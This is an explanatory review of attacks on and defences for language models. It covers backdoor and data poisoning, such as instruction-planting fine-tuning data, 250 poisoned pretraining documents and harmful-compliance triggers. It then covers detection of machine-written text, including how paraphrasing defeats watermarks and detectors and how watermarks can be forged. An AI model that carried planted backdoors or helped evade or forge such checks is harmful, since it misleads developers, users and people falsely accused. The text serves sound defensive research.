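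An attacker can plant a whole instruction in an LLM, not just a wrong label. In *Virtual Prompt Injection*, Jun Yan and colleagues (2023) chose an instruction, such as to describe Joe Biden negatively, and added fine-tuning examples whose answers followed it. The model then answered questions about Biden as if the user had included that instruction. They poisoned 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. The method also made the model insert chosen code into programs and reason step by step.

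They tried two defences. One had ChatGPT rate the quality of the training examples and removed the low-rated ones. The other added an instruction asking the model to answer accurately and without bias. Filtering worked better than the instruction, which helped only slightly. That makes sense, because the instruction works against the backdoor without removing it from the model.

An attacker can also alter a finished model without poisoning its training data. Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin (2023) edited GPT-J to generate the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a misleading name. Checking the training data would not have revealed the change.

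### Searching for the trigger

Many defences rely on triggers being unusual. ONION, by Fanchao Qi and colleagues (2021), looks for words that don't fit their sentence. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. ONION calculates the perplexity of the whole sentence, then removes one word at a time and calculates it again. If an attacker has inserted a rare word into an ordinary sentence, removing it makes the sentence much more probable. ONION deletes every word whose removal lowers the perplexity by more than a set amount, and the program then classifies what is left.

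Xuanli He, one of the survey's authors, worked with other colleagues on a defence that looks at the training data instead. It counts how often each word or grammatical pattern occurs with each label. Suppose half of all reviews are negative and a name occurs in 100 of them. By chance, 50 of those 100 should be negative, give or take 5 or so. If all 100 are negative, the name is very suspicious, and the defender removes every review containing it before training the program. Harmless words such as "dreadful" also tend to occur with one label, so the defender loses some good examples too.

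Mozes and colleagues reported that ONION worked against all five attacks in its original test and that the search for suspicious words was nearly perfect against inserted triggers. They also warned that researchers had tested most such defences on models about the size of BERT, an early language model with roughly a hundred million parameters, rather than on models with billions.

A later paper co-written by Mozes and He reports less favourable results for both defences. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested them on BERT against five kinds of trigger, with 20 per cent of the training data poisoned, and compared them with a new method that merges several models into one. The table shows the percentage of film reviews on which the trigger produced the attacker's label. The last column shows how often a clean model gave that label by mistake.

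| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Word search | Merging | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 | 58 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| An inserted sentence | 100 | 100 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A sentence structure | 96 | 94 | 37 | 19 | 17 |
| Synonyms | 98 | 85 | 97 | 32 | 22 |
| Words that already lean towards one label | 82 | 71 | 52 | 48 | 41 |

ONION did badly even against rare words. It failed completely against an inserted sentence, probably because removing one word from a fluent sentence makes little difference. The word search caught the inserted sentence but missed synonym triggers, which are spread over many ordinary words. An attacker who knows which defence a developer uses can therefore choose a trigger that it misses.

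### Averaging the backdoor away

Merging doesn't require the defender to find the trigger. Arora and colleagues took a backdoored model and several others with the same structure, and averaged each parameter across all of them:

W′ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

W₁ is the parameters of the backdoored model, and the other terms are the parameters of the models merged with it. All the models have learned the same task, so the average still performs it, but averaging weakens a backdoor that only one of them has learned. The other models can have backdoors of their own. When the team merged five models with five different backdoors, the success rate of the rare-word attack fell from 100 to 17 per cent. Adding a clean model lowered it to the 13 per cent in the table, and accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 93 per cent.

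The method also worked on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, which partly addresses the survey's concern about small models. However, the merged models must share a structure and a task, and a backdoor is harder to remove if the attacker has trained it in for longer. When the team merged one clean model with a backdoored model that had trained for three times as long, the attack still worked 67 per cent of the time.

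A backdoor that comes from pretraining is a more serious problem. Pretraining is so expensive that many developers fine-tune the same published model. If that model has a backdoor, the models fine-tuned from it may all have the same one, and averaging them would not remove it. Arora's group planted the backdoors during fine-tuning, so their results don't cover this case.

### How 250 documents poisoned models of every size

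Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's pretraining data to poison it. That assumption made larger models seem harder to poison, because they learn from more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

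Each poisoned document began with text from a normal document, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. In the main comparison each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which allows a simple calculation of the poisoned share:

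- For 600 million parameters, 420,000 out of 12 billion tokens is 0.0035 per cent, or about one token in 29,000.
- For 13 billion parameters, 420,000 out of 260 billion tokens is 0.00016 per cent, or about one token in 619,000.

The attack worked just as well when the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, probably because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. The attacker's job gets easier as models grow, because a larger collection of web text offers more places to plant the same 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's group that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of a typical pretraining collection. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

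An attacker would usually want a model to do something more useful than produce gibberish. The team also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But the attacker in that experiment had access to the fine-tuning data, and getting that access is much harder than publishing text on the web.

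The experiment does not show whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that follows. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The team did not test models above 13 billion parameters or complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation. The results therefore do not show that 250 web pages are enough to take control of a commercial chatbot.

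The defender has an advantage because the attacker must choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. Carlini's group suggests a precaution for web collections that consist only of lists of addresses. Whoever compiles the list can record a *hash*, a short code calculated from each page's contents, and a developer who downloads the page later can check that the code still matches. This detects pages that an attacker changed after the list was made, but not pages that were harmful from the start.

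Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list removing duplicates, recording where data came from and scanning for poisoned examples. Removing duplicates would do little against 250 different documents. A scan for improbable text would easily find the gibberish in this experiment, but it would probably miss fluent English documents that train a model to behave harmfully.

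## Detecting machine-written text and how paraphrasing defeats it

Language models write so fluently that it is hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote an essay. Mozes and colleagues put detection first among their prevention measures and mention its use against misinformation and against plagiarism in student essays and journalism. A filter can block harmful text before anyone sees it, but a detector only identifies text that already exists, so a platform still has to take down the fake story or a teacher has to confront the student. If the detector wrongly flags human writing, these actions harm the person who wrote it.

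### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a program can detect but a reader doesn't notice. The developer adds it while the model is writing. Venugopal and colleagues had already proposed marking machine translations in 2011, so that developers could keep them out of the training data for later translation systems.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known watermarking method for LLMs. Before the model writes each token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a *green* list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a *red* list. The program then adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token over a red one rise about sevenfold. The model therefore usually picks a green token when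 several words would fit, but if only one fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", its score is so far ahead that the model writes it even if it is red.

The split only looks random. The same previous token always produces the same lists, so anyone who knows the procedure can recreate them without access to the model. The detector counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens and calculates:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

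The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is how much that count typically varies by chance. Kirchenbauer's group suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, a threshold that about three in 100,000 human texts should exceed.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green. A human would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the text has 140, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7, and the detector flags it. Now suppose a student paraphrases the text and leaves a quarter of the neighbouring word pairs intact. The excess of 40 shrinks to about 10, so the text has about 110 green tokens, z is about 1.4, and the detector misses it.

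In the group's own test, the detector caught 98.4 per cent of about 500 passages of this length, which averaged 159.5 green tokens. The passages it missed were mostly ones that left the model little choice of words, such as text it had memorised. The false-positive figure is somewhat optimistic because a person who repeats one phrase many times may repeat the same green word each time, so the detector should count each pair of words only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that the z formula is an approximation and produces more false positives in practice than it predicts.

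### Trained classifiers

Unlike watermarking, a trained classifier doesn't need the model developer's cooperation, because it learns to distinguish human from machine text using labelled examples of both. OpenAI built one to recognise text from GPT-2, but it could mistake ChatGPT's writing for human text. The company trained its next detector on the output of 34 language models.

Mozes and colleagues report that this detector had an AUC of 0.97 on text like its training data but only 0.66 on a set of unfamiliar texts. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a machine-written text as more likely to be machine-written than a human-written text. Guessing would score 0.5.

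The rates in OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) are more useful to a teacher. On its "challenge set" of English texts, the detector caught 26 per cent of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the human ones. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written:

- The detector flags 26 of the 100 machine-written essays and misses 74.
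- It also flags 81 of the 900 human essays.

About three in four of the 107 flags are wrong. Ordinary essays may be easier to classify than the challenge set, but even a much better detector would accuse many innocent students if few of the essays were machine-written. OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Mozes and colleagues, who posted their survey the following month, describe the detector without mentioning its withdrawal.

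### Detection without training

LLMs tend to choose probable words, so their writing usually has lower perplexity than human writing. The simplest training-free detectors use a language model to calculate how probable a text is, and flag the text if its probability is above a threshold.

*DetectGPT* (2023), by Mitchell and colleagues, compares the probability of a text with that of many slightly altered versions, which a second model makes by replacing a few words at a time. The suspected source model calculates these probabilities. If that model wrote the text, the original words already tend to have high probability under it, so most changes make the text less probable. Changes to a human text raise its probability about as often as they lower it. The detector therefore flags the text if the original is clearly more probable than the average altered version. For several models, this raised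 the AUC for detecting machine-written news articles by more than 0.1 over the best earlier method of this kind.

DetectGPT is slow because the model must score every altered version of the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids most of that work by looking at the probability of each token separately. A detector of this type also works best when it uses the model that wrote the text, and a teacher usually doesn't know which model that was.

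### Paraphrasing and forgery

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had one model write news passages of about 300 tokens and another paraphrase them up to five times in a row. They also tested a defence proposed by Krishna and colleagues, in which a company stores everything its model writes and searches the store for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked.

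| Detector | Measure | Before paraphrasing | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | Share caught, with 1% false positives | 99.3% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Share caught, with 1% false positives | 100% | 60% |
| DetectGPT | AUC | 0.965 | 0.252 |
| Search of stored answers | Accuracy | 100% | below 60% |

After paraphrasing, DetectGPT did worse than guessing because it usually ranked the human text as more machine-like than the paraphrased text. Paraphrasing defeated the watermark because replacing a word also changes the green list for the next word. Checking text against stored answers worked better, but storing every user's conversations is a serious threat to privacy.

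Paraphrasing has a small drawback. Human raters gave 77 per cent of the paraphrased passages high marks for keeping the original content, so roughly a quarter had lost some of it. A student might have to correct those passages, but a spammer probably wouldn't bother.

Ordinary paraphrasing tools also work against detectors. *AI for scientific integrity* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT answered questions from 32 university courses. The commercial detector GPTZero missed 32 per cent of the answers and OpenAI's detector missed 49 per cent. After a popular paraphrasing tool rewrote the answers, the detectors missed 95 and 98 per cent respectively.

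Sadasivan's group also showed that an attacker can make human text look machine-written. The attacker can work out much of the green list by querying a watermarked model many times and counting which words tend to follow which. They can then write something offensive using green words, and the detector will flag it as the model's output. A watermark is therefore weak evidence against a company or person whom somebody wants to frame.

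### False accusations

Most false positives occur without an attacker. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5 per cent of the American ones as machine-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

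Liang's group attributed the false positives to low perplexity, because people writing in a second language often use a narrower range of words. To test this, they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the false-positive rate fell to 12 per cent. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5 to 57 per cent. These tests are better evidence than the original comparison because the topics and authors stayed the same. They also suggest that students who wrote their own essays could reduce the risk of a false accusation by having ChatGPT revise them. The group acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

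Later results are mixed. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, found median false-positive rates of 55.7 per cent for non-native writers and 3.2 per cent for native writers across six experiments. But according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words. Turnitin sells a detector, so it has an interest in this result, though short texts do give any detector less to work with.

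Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rate ranged from 0 per cent for Binoculars to 100 per cent for one of the simplest probability tests. After native-speaking editors improved the English, the rate for Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25 to 32 per cent, while the rate for another detector, MAGE, fell from 17 to 8 per cent. This suggests that poor English is not the whole explanation, since editing should then have lowered both rates.

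This complicates the finding by Liang's group but does not refute it, because Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native writers for comparison. It does show that whether "AI detectors" are biased is too general a question, and that a university needs to know its own detector's false-positive rate on writing like its students'.

Some commercial detectors now do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram when the researchers counted only essays labelled "AI" as a whole. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, so a university that wants to catch partial use of AI has to accept more false accusations. Because applicants submit several essays, their chance of at least one false flag is higher than the rate for a single essay.

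### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any detector. It depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources write identically and 1 if they never write the same thing. The best possible AUC satisfies:

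AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

As machine text becomes more like human text, the total variation distance (TV) between them approaches 0, and even the best detector does little better than guessing. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in 60 per cent of its passages, people use it in 50 per cent, and nothing else distinguishes them. Then TV is 0.1, and no detector that sees a single passage can have an AUC above 0.595.

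*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that a detector may see more than one passage. As the number of independent samples grows, TV between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. In the invented example, 100 passages from the same source raise the limit on the AUC to about 0.95. Longer passages help in a similar way. The paraphrased text above, with 55 per cent green tokens, escaped detection at 200 tokens, but with the same share z would reach 4 at 1,600 tokens.

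Both sides are right about different cases. A platform that suspects an account of spreading misinformation may have hundreds of its posts, while a teacher often has one short essay and no assurance that the same author wrote all of it. The theorem also doesn't establish how close machine text will get to human text. In 2026, model-written text still had recognisable patterns, and a watermark adds another difference, though paraphrasing can remove it.

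### SynthID-Text and its successors

Google DeepMind has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). Its method, SynthID-Text, draws several candidates for the next word using the model's normal probabilities, then picks one through a knockout tournament decided by a secret key and the preceding words. In a test Google published, some Gemini users received answers from a watermarked model, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make the writing worse, but user ratings don't measure whether the watermark survives paraphrasing.

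Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude models released from August 2026 onward. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, and that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Text that Claude only lightly proofread may contain too few of its words for the watermark to be detectable. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it could therefore face the same suspicion as someone who had Claude write it.

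OpenAI announced its own text watermark in October. Its detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but only 17 per cent once a quarter of the words have changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). If 100 of 1,000 answers of that length were machine-written, the detector would flag about 80 of them and 9 human answers. If a quarter of the words in the machine-written answers were changed, it would flag 17 of them and the same 9 human answers, so about a third of the flags would be wrong.

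Outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published test on Claude without having the key. In the test, the model copies a string of digits and then chooses one of four words. A watermark should bias the choice in a way that depends on the digits. The test detected no such bias in ten configurations, although Anthropic had said the model was watermarked. A redesigned test found a bias in Claude Fable 5.1 and none in two Claude models without watermarks. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and refused some strings of digits more than others, so the planned test was inconclusive. After Anthropic watermarked the other two models, one of them showed a similar bias, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation.

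### The legal duty to mark text

These companies are responding to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output. Following the July 2026 amendment, the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August, and providers had until 2 December to make older ones comply, a deadline also given in Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Providers don't have to mark text generated before August, according to the trade news site PPC Land, but anyone who publishes such text after that date must label it.

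Companies have met the duty in different ways. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, and by early December its list of marked models extended back to Claude Opus 3. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI chose to mark ChatGPT's text only in the EU and to let businesses that build on its models opt in.

A watermark is useful only to someone who can check for it. Anthropic limits its text detector to approved users, such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. This makes forgery and evasion harder, since an attacker with a public detector could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. But each company's key detects only its own watermark, so a teacher would need a separate check for every major model. Under the code of practice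 that accompanies Article 50, the date for making detectors work together is 2 February 2027.

The duty will probably help identify text mainly from people who aren't trying to hide anything. A student can paraphrase the text, and someone running a disinformation campaign can use a downloaded model that adds no watermark.

### Distrust and personalised persuasion

Mozes and colleagues expected that machine-written text indistinguishable from human writing would make the public increasingly distrust digital media. Their example was the CounterCloud project, which had already produced a complete news platform that ran without human intervention. They thought personalisation could make the problem worse, because a model can adapt misinformation to each reader's interests. They also cited Kirk and colleagues, who warned of dependence on personalised models, loss of privacy and greater political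 polarisation.

Some developments in 2026 fit the forecast about distrust. Axios reported in August that LinkedIn was testing a button for posts that seem like "AI slop", and that the newsletter platform Substack had built in Pangram's detector. The September study of admissions essays found that AI-written essays were common but counted against applicants. This evidence is indirect, since platform policies and admissions decisions don't measure what the public believes.

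Better detection would do little about personalised persuasion, because a reader who learns that a machine wrote a message still doesn't know whether the message is true or who had the machine write it.
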